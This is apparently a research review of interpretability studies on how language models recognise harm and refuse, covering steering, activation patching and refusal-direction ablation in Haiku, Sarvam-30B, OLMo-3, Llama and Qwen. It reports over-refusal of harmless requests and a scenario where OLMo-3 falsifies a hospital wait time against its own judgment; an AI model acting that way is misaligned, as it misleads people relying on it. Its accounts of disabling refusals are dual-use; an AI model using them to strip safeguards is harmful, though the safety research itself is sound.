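Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *Circuits Updates* that part of the route to an apology or a warning can also make Haiku give wrong answers. Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they wrote. When they added a sentence in which the user stated a harmful purpose, its accuracy fell to 48.1 percent, about the same as guessing.

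The model still represented the relevant facts, since a feature that marks correct answers was more active on the correct option in about 93 percent of the questions. The error arose in the attention heads that copy the chosen answer forward. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and a good match makes the model take in more information from that earlier token. A feature labelled "refuse and redirect", which is usually active when the assistant detects harm and offers an alternative, contributed to the query. When the keys contained harm-detection features, this feature reduced the match, so the heads often failed to favour the correct answer.

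Turning down this one feature restored accuracy to 93 percent. Turning down harm detection on the correct answer didn't work consistently, but turning it up on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81 percent. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model's assessment of harm may be spread across more features and layers than "refuse and redirect" is. A score near 50 percent fits their description of attention that no longer distinguishes the options well, because accuracy should have been close to zero if the model were deliberately choosing the wrong option.

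The "refuse and redirect" feature also changes which letter the model chooses, so it is more than an output gate for apologies, and the harm signal feeding it affects behaviour in at least two ways. Llama's and Qwen's letter choices showed no such effect in the experiments by Epifantsev and colleagues, but those questions did not state an intention to do harm. The Haiku results, which Anthropic published as preliminary notes, may not apply to other models.

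### The claim of a gate in the last layer

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, claim to have found a gate at the very end of the network. They ran pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless prompts through six Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 models. They then replaced one component's activations in the harmful run with those from the harmless run and measured how the prediction of the next token changed:

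indirect effect = distance before − distance after

The distance compares the token probabilities in the harmful run with those in the harmless run. A distance of 0 means they are identical, and 2 means they do not overlap. If replacing a component reduces the distance from 1.2 to 0.9, the component's indirect effect is 0.3. A positive effect means the component carried some of the difference between the two prompts.

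Effects were close to zero in the middle layers and positive in the late ones, mostly in the MLPs. They were negative in the last layer, where the replacement moved the output further from the harmless prediction. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that late MLPs produce a signal about harm and that a sparse set of neurons in the last layer uses it to let the harmful content through or produce a refusal.

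Their experiment on neurons doesn't support the last step. They replaced small blocks of neighbouring neurons and found no statistically significant peak in any layer. They take this as a sign that only a few neurons matter, but if a few neurons formed a gate, replacing the block that contained them should have had a large effect. A function spread over many neurons would explain the result at least as well as a function confined to a few.

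The negative effect in the last layer is also puzzling. According to the paper, the replacement covered every token's activations in that layer. If so, the model would have been in the same state as on the harmless prompt and produced the same output, making the effect as large and positive as possible. A negative value suggests that the replacement covered only part of the state or that the tokens of the two prompts didn't line up. Either would disturb the output even if there were no gate.

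The measure also does not distinguish harm from topic. One pair of prompts consisted of requests for a tutorial on making a bomb and a tutorial on making a book, which a model should continue differently even if it does not treat bombs as harmful. In the closer study of that pair, the most likely next token for the harmful request was "calor", the Spanish word for heat. After replacements in two of the late layers, it became "shelter". Neither word looks like the start of a refusal or a tutorial, so the change doesn't clearly show a shift from refusing to complying. The study provides some evidence that late MLPs turn differences between prompts into different outputs, but little evidence of a sparse gate.

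### One harm direction in six languages

Comparing languages is another way to separate recognising harm from refusing, because the same request can be equally dangerous in English and Tamil while the model refuses it in only one of them. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied this in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the main Indian languages that reasons in writing before it answers. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which nearly every layer has 128 smaller networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP. Each of these layers sends each token to six of the 128 experts and to one additional expert that processes every token.

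The pair used 100 harmful prompts, each matched with a harmless one, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For every language and layer, they computed a harm direction from the prompts and a refusal direction from the point where the model gave its verdict. A probe identified a prompt's language with 99.6 percent accuracy at layer 1 but only 40 percent at layer 11 (guessing gives 17 percent), so the middle of this 19-layer network represents much of the content in a form that depends less on language.

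At layer 11 the harm directions were also nearly the same across languages, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between English and the Indian languages. The change that accompanied a refusal was almost perpendicular to the harm direction. Their similarity was at most 0.10 at any layer when averaged over languages, and up to 0.15 in Tamil. The change developed late, growing in length from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar separation between harm and refusal in ordinary chat models.

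As the experiments with category residuals showed, perpendicular directions can still be causally connected, so Kompella and Mahajan tested the connection by steering. Adding the harm direction once at layer 10 made refusal words more likely for a couple of layers, but the effect was gone by the output. When they added it at every generated token, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful prompts in Indian languages that it had been answering (95 percent interval 50 to 78), and only 4 percent of harmless ones. A random direction of the same length worked in about 13 percent of cases. The refusal direction itself hardly worked, but they tried it on only five cases at a time.

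They conclude that refusal in this model develops over the course of the reply instead of in one pass through the layers. The single-step test is weak support for this, because the refusal words had a probability of around 10⁻¹⁷ at the output even without steering. The model was probably still about to write part of its reasoning, so no harm signal would have made an apology the next word. The repeated steering is better evidence. It suggests a plausible route in which each push can affect what the model writes in its reasoning, which the model then reads when it decides whether to refuse.

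Lindsey and colleagues observed that in Haiku, too, harm recognition depended on the model's own words. When a puzzle disguised a dangerous request, Haiku began to answer because it hadn't put the hidden word together internally. Its harm features became active once it had written the topic out. Together with features for the start of a new sentence, these produced a refusal beginning with "However".

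The layer at which steering was applied mattered in Sarvam too. In a separate sweep, steering produced refusals in 93 percent of cases at layer 8, 80 percent at layer 10, 47 percent at layer 12 and 29 percent at layer 14. These figures are approximate, since the main experiment gave 65 percent at layer 10. But the decline is consistent with the model having already used its judgment by about layer 12.

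#### Shared judgment, separate execution

For each language and layer, Kompella and Mahajan next listed the ten experts whose use varied most with whether the prompt was harmful. At layer 11, English shared five to seven of its ten experts with each Indian language. The average overlap was 0.43, measured as the number of shared experts divided by the number of distinct experts across the two lists. At layer 18, the last one, at most two experts were shared and the overlap was 0.03, no better than chance (0.04).

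In Sarvam, languages seem to share the evaluation of harm but not the step that turns it into a refusal, which is the reverse of a shared gate. Someone who inspected only the harm direction would expect the model to be equally careful in every language, while its refusals alone might suggest that it understood danger better in English. On the account of attitudes in the second section, the model's aversion to harm would have much the same basis in each language but different degrees of uptake.

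The evidence for separate execution is weaker than the evidence for a shared judgment. Kompella and Mahajan chose the experts for their correlation with harmful prompts, not with refusals. If the experts in the last layer no longer respond much to harm, each language's top ten would be close to random, and the lists would hardly overlap whatever produces the refusal. They also traced much of the final push towards refusing to the expert that processes every token, which all six languages use. They call the separate sets of experts only a candidate explanation for the gap between languages.

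The strength of the judgment also varies by language. The harm direction was 37.4 units long in English, compared with 22 to 25 in the other languages, and a probe detected harm about 7 percentage points more accurately in English. Kompella and Mahajan say that the gap isn't a failure to detect harm, but adding more of the harm direction would also restore refusals if the signal had been too weak. The model may recognise harm in Tamil in the same way as in English, but less strongly.

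At the end of the route, two components worked against each other. The experts in layer 18 pushed towards refusal, and the attention operation in the same layer pushed against it almost as hard. Halving the attention output made the model refuse 54 percent of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 1 of 35 harmless ones. It also raised perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by about 9 percent on ordinary text. Doubling the experts' output more than doubled perplexity and produced garbled replies instead of clear refusals. A late component can therefore control refusal without writing it, which makes the idea of a single output gate harder to apply here.

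Nearly all of this evidence comes from one model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, judged which replies were refusals. It agreed with a simple text search in 38 of 39 sampled cases, but people didn't check the labels on a large scale. Refusal was the only behaviour measured, so it is unclear whether warnings and moral verdicts in the six languages depend on the same harm direction.

A partial check on Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, found some of the same structure. It complied with 28 percent of harmful prompts in the Indian languages and 7 percent in English, and its harm-related experts again overlapped in the middle layers but not at the output. Late experts pushed towards refusal, while attention pushed against it. But this version of Qwen3 doesn't reason before it answers, so the comparison can't test whether refusal builds up during the reply.

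## What the refusal decision reads

The experiments so far connect refusal mainly with signs of danger. But a language model also has moral knowledge that has little to do with danger, such as that a shopper who keeps extra change is dishonest, or that the dog in the fable loses its bone through greed. If refusal depended on a general moral judgment, this knowledge should affect refusals too. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3, the model that kept its moral judgments after losing its refusals. In this work, the refusal decision "reads" information if changing that information changes the decision.

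### Swapping moral content between requests

To find where OLMo-3 represents moral content, Reblitz-Richardson first compared morally loaded texts with neutral ones from three collections: Moral Stories, which contrasts actions, Understanding Fables, which requires the reader to infer a moral, and ETHICS, which contains everyday statements about conduct. A pair might describe a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist and a driver who only slows down for one. For each collection, the difference between the mean layer 16 activations for moral and neutral texts gave one direction. The three directions define a moral subspace, which contains every mixture of them. The main experiment used a larger subspace of up to 16 directions, ranked by how much of the variation between moral and neutral texts each one captured.

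The second step was to write pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite moral verdicts, such as a request for help with embezzling an employer's money and a request for help with managing it honestly. Patching then moves content from one request's run into the other's, but only within a chosen slice of the subspace:

patched h = h + P(h′ − h)

Here h and h′ are the activations for the two requests, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies in the slice. In the toy example from the first section, the harmless mean was (2, 2) and the harmful mean was (5, 6). A full patch would turn (2, 2) into (5, 6). If the slice contained only the first number, the patch would give (5, 2).

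After each patch, Reblitz-Richardson measured activations at the last token before the reply, along both the refusal direction and a judgment direction. The judgment direction was computed from the difference between activations that precede an approving verdict and those that precede a disapproving one. Both measurements are internal to the model, so the experiment does not measure how many replies changed.

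As Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, explains, transfer is the share of the full patch's effect that a restricted patch reproduces:

transfer = change caused by the restricted patch ÷ change caused by the full patch

In the first 23 pairs, a full patch changed the refusal reading by 0.0833, and a patch confined to the three original moral directions changed it by 0.0282, so the transfer was 0.34. Patching three random directions changed it by only 0.0005, so the effect depends on which directions are patched.

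### Where the refusal curve levels off

Reblitz-Richardson then widened the slice from one direction to 16. A second batch of 19 pairs brought the total for refusal to 42.

| Moral directions in the patch | Judgment transfer | Refusal transfer | 95% interval for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 |

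If refusal and moral judgment depended on the same evaluation, the two columns should rise together. They do up to three directions. After that, refusal stays roughly level, even though the extra moral content in the later directions evidently reaches the end of the prompt, where it continues to change the judgment reading.

A patch along the harm direction alone, computed from harmful and harmless requests, gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, about as much as any of the moral slices. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a perception of harm and not on the wider moral content. The pattern fits a simple formula in which refusal transfer equals judgment transfer up to a ceiling of 0.25. The close fit is weak support for the formula because three of the four refusal figures are nearly equal, and a flat line would fit those three well.

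At 16 directions the refusal transfer was 0.24, which leaves 76 percent of the full patch's effect on refusal outside the moral subspace. Some of that effect probably comes from harm, because much of the harm direction also lies outside the subspace. But the harm direction reproduced only a third of the full effect, so the experiment gives better evidence about what has little influence on refusal in OLMo-3 than about what drives it. Most of what moves the refusal reading remains unidentified, and could include further aspects of harm, the topic of the request or details of its wording.

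A small part of the effect may come from moral content other than harm. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the three-direction moral patch, the patch still changed the refusal reading by 0.0133. The interval (0.005 to 0.023) excluded zero, but the change was smaller than 0.0238, the smallest the experiment could reliably detect.

The first of the 16 directions captured the most variation and was the closest to harm, yet patching it alone hardly changed either reading. This is a reason for caution about methods that rank directions by size.

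### A gate that post-training adds

OLMo-3 acquired its moral directions and its refusal direction at different times. Reblitz-Richardson compared the model's checkpoints, copies that its developers saved throughout training and released. The moral subspace formed during pretraining, when the model learned to predict ordinary text, and by the end of that stage its similarity to the final version had reached 0.999. Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, rotated the subspace but didn't rebuild it.

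In the pretrained model, the same comparison of harmful and harmless requests gave only a weak precursor of the assistant's refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes the refusal gate as newly built by post-training. The low similarity may exaggerate how new the gate is, because the assistant's direction comes from a formatting token that the model learns to use only in post-training. A pretrained model could have a related signal elsewhere in the prompt.

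The assistant's refusal signal also occupies an unusually narrow part of the network's activity. A common measure of width is the participation ratio:

(sum of variances)² ÷ sum of squared variances

If the activations varied equally along ten independent directions and no others, the ratio would be 10. In OLMo-3, it was 14.7 at the last token before the reply, compared with 40 to 63 at tokens in the text itself. Within this narrow space, the refusal and judgment directions were close to perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson points out that this alone doesn't make them causally separate, so the patches were necessary.

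The gate in OLMo-3 seems to combine many small contributions to the refusal signal, even though the channel is narrow. It took 67 attention heads to account for 80 percent of the contribution from heads, and the strongest head supplied about 12 percent. None of the ten strongest heads was clearly copying either moral content or harm.

### How firm the OLMo-3 result is

The difference between judgment and refusal is less certain than it appears in the table. For the patch with three moral directions, the difference in transfer was 0.21, with a 95 percent interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would settle whether there is a difference. The difference at 16 directions is larger, at 0.42, but has no interval.

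The argument therefore relies on the refusal plateau appearing in both batches. It did, but in the new pairs alone its interval reached zero. The judgment figures come from pairs that both analyses share, so the second batch tests only the refusal curve.

OLMo-3 is also an awkward model for this experiment because it seldom refuses some kinds of harmful request. On a graded series of requests that differed mainly in the user's intention, it refused only about 17 percent even at the most harmful level. On another set of harmful requests, it refused around 60 percent. The lower rate could be due to a gate that responds more to alarming content than to intention, as Reblitz-Richardson suggests, or to poor safety training. A result from a model with weak refusals also may not apply to one that refuses consistently.

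A separate ablation experiment complicates the claim that moral judgment is irrelevant to refusal in OLMo-3. Removing the judgment direction at one layer raised refusals from 62 to 74 percent of 100 harmful requests, whereas removing random directions changed no decisions. Judgment may therefore have some influence on refusal, or the judgment direction may overlap with part of the gate. Removing the refusal direction by the same method reversed half of the model's decisions, 33 from answering to refusing and 17 from refusing to answering, although another method of removal had ended the refusals on a similar set.

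Patching within a subspace can also give misleading results. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network in which one unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while another could affect the output but is normally inactive. A patch along a direction that combines the two uses the variation in the first unit to activate the second. The output changes as if the experimenter had found the working mechanism, but the network doesn't normally use that route.

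One sign of this problem is a patch that has a much larger effect than replacing the whole component. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives an example from the earlier work, where patching a single direction reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole component changed it by 8 percent. The OLMo-3 patches always had less effect than the full patch. Patching random directions had almost no effect, and the moral directions came from comparing texts instead of searching for the largest effect. The illusion therefore seems unlikely here, though these checks can't exclude it.

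Reblitz-Richardson is the study's only author, and its conclusion changed as the evidence accumulated. With 11 pairs, refusal seemed to use features outside the moral subspace. With 23, moral content seemed to affect refusal less than it affected judgment, and only the widening slices led to the claim about harm. Reblitz-Richardson published these changes as dated amendments, so they are easy to check. Even so, a test by another team, with the analysis fixed in advance, would be more valuable than another result from the same project.

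### From refusing to acting

An assistant can act badly without writing a dangerous answer, so one might expect a harm signal that affects refusal to restrain its actions too. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, asked OLMo-3 to choose actions in invented workplaces and, in separate runs, to say which action was right. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, but staff jobs depend on a bonus for keeping it under 30. The model judged that the employee should enter the true figure, but when it played the employee, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

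In 19 percent of the scenarios selected because the model's actions varied or contradicted its judgment, the model usually chose an action it had judged wrong. This fell to 10 percent when the same scenarios contained no pressure to misbehave. The model's actions, too, therefore follow its moral judgment only partly.

If actions depended on the same narrow harm signal as refusals, the model should have contradicted itself least when the wrong choice would hurt an absent person. It contradicted itself in 22 percent of those scenarios, about as often as in scenarios about honesty or favouritism. This result leaves open whether harm affects actions and refusals in the same way, because only 18 scenarios involved harm to an absent person and the comparison could detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more.

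### Three other models

Reblitz-Richardson repeated parts of the work on three other open models. The table compares the effect of patching only the moral subspace with the effect of removing the refusal direction. Moral-judgment accuracy is the share of 48 multiple-choice scenarios that a model answered correctly.

| Model | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer | Harm direction alone | Moral-judgment accuracy before and after removal |
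|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.75 → 0.604 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Qwen's refusals seem to depend on more than the harm direction, since the moral subspace transferred more than harm alone. It is unclear whether they use as much moral content as its judgments do, because the difference was 0.12 with an interval that includes zero (−0.04 to 0.25), and only 19 pairs were suitable for the test.

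The evidence in GPT-OSS is correlational. While the model was reasoning, its refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. At the end of the request, the similarity with harm was 0.977, but this is weak evidence because the two directions came from overlapping comparisons of the same kind of prompt. No single direction removed the model's refusals while leaving its text coherent, so Reblitz-Richardson did not attempt the causal test.

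GPT-OSS's reasoning can change whether it refuses. Altering that reasoning led it to refuse all seven harmless requests in one test and to answer six of ten harmful requests it had previously refused. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test, the model answered five of ten harmful requests. The samples are tiny, but the result agrees with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the chain of thought influences refusal in four other reasoning models.

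*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* reports a similar complication in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. It distinguishes a harmfulness direction, a refusal direction and a third direction for whether the prompt and the model's reasoning fit together. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed behaviour smoothly, though strong steering damaged the model's abilities. Steering along the refusal direction made the model deliberate endlessly, and steering along the third changed how much it relied on its own reasoning. In a model of this kind, a harm signal at the end of the request may be only the first input to a decision the model has yet to reason about.

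### Why Llama is an exception to the gate account

Reblitz-Richardson's first results on Llama were confusing because the patching was done at too late a layer, layer 16. Adding harmful content there raised the refusal reading, but removing it had no consistent effect. At layers 8, 12 and 14, removing it did lower the reading. Llama seems to compute the refusal decision before layer 16, so Reblitz-Richardson discarded the layer-16 figures on what Llama's refusals depend on and repeated the test at layer 12.

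There, the moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the full patch's effect on refusal, compared with 0.79 of its effect on judgment. The harm direction alone reproduced 0.59. Four harm directions together accounted for the moral content that affected refusal no better than four sentiment directions did. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on moral information beyond harm.

The choice of layer matters for OLMo-3 too. At layer 12, its refusal transfer was 0.43 and its judgment transfer 0.53, a gap of 0.10 instead of 0.42. Reblitz-Richardson still classifies the model as using mainly harm, but a gap of 0.12 was too uncertain to classify Qwen. The difference in refusal transfer between Llama (0.85) and OLMo-3 (0.43) at this layer is clearer than the gap within OLMo-3, but these figures have no published intervals.

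The ablation results also set Llama apart. Removing its refusal direction reduced its accuracy on 48 moral questions from 0.75 (36 correct) to 0.60 (29 correct). Accuracy was about 0.747 after removing random directions of equal strength and 0.75 after removing a direction for the assistant's voice. When the refusal direction was removed at half strength, the model already answered four fewer questions correctly, while its refusal rate was still 90 percent. At full strength, it still refused 47.5 percent of harmful requests. Moral judgment therefore began to decline before refusal did, which damage to a pure output gate would not explain.

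Llama may use a common moral evaluation for both tasks. Alternatively, its refusal direction may mix moral content with a signal to refuse, so that removing it damages two separate mechanisms. The random directions don't control for this second possibility.

Removing refusal can also change decisions with no obvious connection to morality. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two open models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, with edited versions that no longer refused. Each model predicted whether shares would rise or fall, a task that none of the versions refused. The edited versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in Gemma and 7.4 in Qwen. Refusal and optimism about shares are unlikely to depend on the same evaluation, so Llama's lower score on moral questions could also be a side effect of removing refusal.

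But a side effect of ablation can't explain the patching result, which doesn't depend on removing anything. In Llama, moral content affects the refusal reading about as strongly as it affects the judgment reading. The two experiments have different weaknesses, and both suggest that refusal and moral judgment are more closely connected in Llama than in OLMo-3.

Llama could still have an output gate that takes its input from a rich moral evaluation. If the result holds, it does rule out the general claim that refusal in chat models is a gate with no access to the model's wider moral judgment. An experimenter could test whether that judgment is a shared evaluation in the full sense by patching the same moral content into Llama and checking whether its warnings and its verdicts on other people's conduct change along with its refusals.

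## What training builds and what it leaves alone

The post-training that turns a base model into an assistant could make it refuse harmful requests by improving its judgment of harm, by building an output gate for refusals, or by linking an existing judgment to an existing gate. In OLMo-3, the moral subspace formed during pretraining, but the refusal direction had only a weak precursor at that stage, which suggests that the judgment comes first. To see whether other models follow the same pattern, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 base models with their chat versions.

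### Eighteen models before and after post-training

The pairs come from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and have 1 to 27 billion parameters. In each layer, the team examined the vectors that attention and the MLP add to the residual stream. To measure recognition of harm, they trained a probe on each of these vectors:

probability of harm = σ(w · u + b)

Here u is the added vector, w and b are numbers fitted to labelled prompts, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

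To measure refusal writing, they converted the residual stream at each stage into scores for the next token, as if the network ended there. They then compared a set of refusal words with a set of compliance words:

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(z_r) − log Σ exp(z_c)

The z_r are the scores of the refusal words and the z_c those of the compliance words. The result equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two sets' total probabilities. A component's writing score is the change it makes:

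writing = evidence after − evidence before

Suppose that before an MLP acts, the refusal words have a total probability of 20 percent and the compliance words 10 percent. The evidence is ln 2, or 0.69. If the MLP changes these figures to 40 and 5 percent, the evidence becomes ln 8, or 2.08, so the MLP has added 1.39. The team subtracted the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones, so a component that makes every reply equally more apologetic scores zero.

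The probes could already separate harmful from harmless prompts in the base models, and post-training didn't systematically improve them. Attention probes did better than MLP probes in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. Adding attention's output made the two groups easier to separate in the residual stream, but adding the MLP's output made almost no difference.

Refusal writing changed far more, mainly in the MLPs:

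| Measure | Attention | MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which total writing rose | 12 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Negative writing ÷ positive writing | 1.66 → 1.20 | 0.78 → 0.32 |
| Positive writing on refusal words ÷ positive writing on other word sets | 0.77 → 1.63 | 1.10 → 4.20 |

In the base models, one MLP's push towards refusal largely cancelled another's push against it. After post-training, the pushes towards refusal clearly outweighed the pushes against it. The last row shows that the MLPs did not simply begin to write everything more strongly. The writing also moved towards the output. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive writing before post-training and 64 percent after.

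But the chat models' inputs included their usual formatting tokens, while the base models' did not. Weng and colleagues gave both versions of six models exactly the same text and measured them at the same token. MLP writing still rose in all six pairs, though only from 0.66 to 1.06 in Qwen3.5-9B. The share in the last quarter of layers rose in only two pairs, and in Llama-3.1-8B it fell slightly, from 25 to 23 percent. So post-training reliably strengthens refusal writing, but the move to late layers seems to depend on the chat format as well as on the weights.

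These results don't show that the base models already had a fully formed judgment of harm. The probe's score depends only on how it ranks the prompts, so post-training could have made the harm signal much larger without raising the score. As with Llorente-Saguer's base models, the probes may also have detected only knowledge of the topic, which post-training could then turn into an assessment of the request.

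The rise in refusal writing is also ambiguous, because post-training could have built a gate or connected information about harm to one the base model already had. Some base models can already decline. Orgad and colleagues searched replies to harmful requests for refusals and warnings, and found them in 48 percent of cases for the base version of Qwen2.5-14B and 19 percent for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding a chat model's refusal direction to its base version could help separate the two explanations. If the base model then refused, at least part of the gate existed before post-training.

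### Counting refusal words

The writing score counts refusal words, so it inevitably favours components near the output. A component that classified a request as harmful and passed this information on would score close to zero unless it also made a word such as "sorry" more likely. Reading each layer as if the network ended there adds to the problem, because early layers may hold the same information in a form that doesn't yet correspond to words. The score also misses refusals that don't use the words it counts. For example, an assistant might respond to a question about poisons with a helpline number, or with a partial answer and a warning, without opening with a stock phrase.

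Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis in three models with three other word sets. One used only "I" for refusal. The other two came from the models' own replies and included words such as "cannot", "unable" and "illegal". MLP writing rose from base to chat model with every set, and it exceeded attention writing in 11 of 12 combinations. The findings therefore don't depend on one word set. But all the sets consist mostly of words from stock refusals, so the check doesn't answer the objection that the score can only detect the writing of an apology.

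The objection matters most for the results on reasoning. In six Qwen models that reason before they answer, probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, although less well in the middle. MLP refusal writing was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. It jumped to a median of 16.8 at the start of the visible answer, corresponding to a factor of roughly 19 million in the ratio of refusal words to compliance words. With reasoning switched off, it was 13.9 at the same point.

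The jump at the start of the answer marks when these models write the apology, but they may have decided to refuse much earlier. As with Sarvam-30B, a model in the middle of its reasoning isn't about to write an apology, even if it has already settled on refusing.

### From attention to the later MLPs

The same team also tested whether attention and the MLPs form one route. They took 100 pairs of matched harmful and harmless requests and copied the output of selected attention layers from one run into the other, at the last token before the answer. They then repeated the patch while resetting selected later MLPs to the outputs they had produced without it. If the effect of the patch travels through those MLPs, resetting them should block it:

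share blocked = (effect of patch − effect left after reset) ÷ effect of patch

Without intervention, Gemma-4-12B refused 14 of the 100 harmless requests. It refused 58 when it received attention outputs from the harmful requests, and 16 when the team also reset the later MLPs. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 11, 39 and 14. Resetting the MLPs blocked 82 to 87 percent of the effect on refusal evidence in Gemma and 65 to 69 percent in Qwen3-8B, but only 11 to 19 percent in Qwen3.5-9B. In a separate comparison on three models, resetting attention in the same later layers blocked at most 19 percent of the effect, and in two of the models it increased the effect.

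This is the study's best evidence of a link, because it shows that information attention collects from the request leads to refusals through the MLPs. But the test doesn't isolate a small gate, since resetting randomly chosen later MLPs also blocked 30 percent of the effect in Qwen3-8B, and 74 to 84 percent in Gemma, nearly as much as resetting the selected ones. The patched attention layers weren't especially early either. In the separate comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, they were layers 10 to 17 of 32, whereas attention's advantage in recognising harm was greatest near the start of the network.

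It is also unclear whether the patch carries a judgment of harm, a partly formed decision to refuse, or both, because it copies everything that attention adds at that token. The reply-inversion test could help distinguish these possibilities. When Gemma reasoned before answering, the patch had almost no effect, with 8 refusals before it and 9 after, as we would expect if its reasoning had already determined whether it would refuse.

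Weng and colleagues also used the two measurements to diagnose mistakes. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused had higher recognition scores than those they answered, and usually more refusal writing. Over-refusal therefore seems to come at least partly from mistaking harmless requests for harmful ones, and not only from an overactive gate. The team also trained a classifier to choose which safety or helpfulness reminder, if any, to add to a request. Averaged over successful jailbreaks, ordinary requests and over-refused ones, the error rate was 62 percent without reminders. It fell to 38 percent when the classifier used recognition alone, 35 percent with refusal writing alone and 30 percent with both. The rates are high because many of the test prompts were ones the models had already got wrong, but the improvement from combining the signals suggests that they carry different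 information.

### Weights for writing harmful answers

A model that doesn't refuse a dangerous request still has to write the answer. Orgad and colleagues looked for the weights that make this possible in Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen2.5 models. For each weight, they estimated how much harder it would be for the model to reproduce a set of harmful answers if that weight were zero. They selected the weights with the largest effect, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary instructions, and set the remaining selected weights to zero. This removed 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of all weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

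The team scored answers from 0, for a refusal or a harmless reply, to 1, for a complete and useful answer to a harmful request. When they had already started the harmful answer for the model, removing the weights lowered Llama's score from 0.55 to 0.04. Removing the weights made the models refuse more, but this can't be the whole explanation, because with refusals disabled as well, the models often replied to harmful requests with repetitive or broken text. Zeroing an equal number of random weights of similar size had no effect. The method does not separate every ability so cleanly. It failed to isolate factual knowledge, since removing weights for trivia reduced harmful writing roughly in proportion.

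Different types of harm share many of these weights, and hardly any of them overlap with the weights for trivia. In one test, the team identified weights using only requests for malware and excluded any that also belonged to the category they planned to test. Removing the remaining weights still reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Removing harm-related weights didn't prevent the broad misalignment that narrow fine-tuning can cause, so these weights don't account for every kind of misbehaviour. Other researchers have connected that misalignment with persona features.

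The models could still recognise and explain harm, with some losses. After the experimenters bypassed the refusals, Qwen2.5-14B still recognised most harmful requests, and the models could still explain what was wrong with a request. Llama still labelled every harmful request as harmful, but it also mislabelled 32 percent of harmless ones, up from 2 percent. These losses are small compared with the collapse in harmful writing, but large enough to suggest that recognising and explaining harm isn't completely separate from the ability to write harmful content.

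This shared mechanism is better understood as a means of producing harmful answers than as the refusal gate or a shared evaluation. It can't be the refusal gate, because removing it reduces harmful answers even from a model that can no longer refuse. It also spreads over more layers than refusal does. If it were the evaluation, recognition and explanation should have collapsed when it was removed. A pharmacist with two broken wrists can't mix a poison, but she still knows which ones are lethal, and her injury doesn't affect whether she would want to mix one. Similarly, removing these weights makes a model less able to cause harm without making it more averse to doing so.

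Malware and hate speech have little in common as text, yet they depend on the same weights. A possible explanation is that chat models learn to refuse both. The side effects of the removal support this. Llama refused 70 percent of harmless questions about financial advice, a subject close to requests that models refuse, up from 2 percent. Qwen2.5-14B began 73 percent of its answers to such questions with an apology and then usually answered. Post-training may therefore group different harms together because the model must treat them alike, even if the shared weights don't themselves judge harm.

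Explanation and restraint may also be connected. When Orgad and colleagues removed weights that Qwen2.5-14B needed to explain harm, its harmfulness score on answers the researchers had started for it rose from 0.17 to 0.51. Some of the weights that support explanation therefore seem to help restrain harmful answers, as we would expect if explanation and restraint used a common evaluation. The finding rests on one model, because removing the explanation weights from Llama made its text incoherent.

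### Two stages in OLMo-3

If safety training separates harmful writing from other abilities, the separation should be weaker in base models. It was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing weights cut harmfulness by 92 percent in the chat model and 48 percent in the base model, with a loss of no more than 5 percentage points in trivia accuracy. Harmfulness fell by 94 percent in the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, but that model already refused many requests, so it isn't a clean example of a model without safety training.

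OLMo-3's published checkpoints allow a closer comparison. Its developers first trained the base model on example replies (supervised fine-tuning), then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Orgad and colleagues removed harmful-writing weights at each stage and disabled refusals to see what remained. When they allowed trivia accuracy to fall by up to 10 points, removing the weights reduced harmfulness by 38.5 percent in the model from the first stage and by 94 percent in the model from the second.

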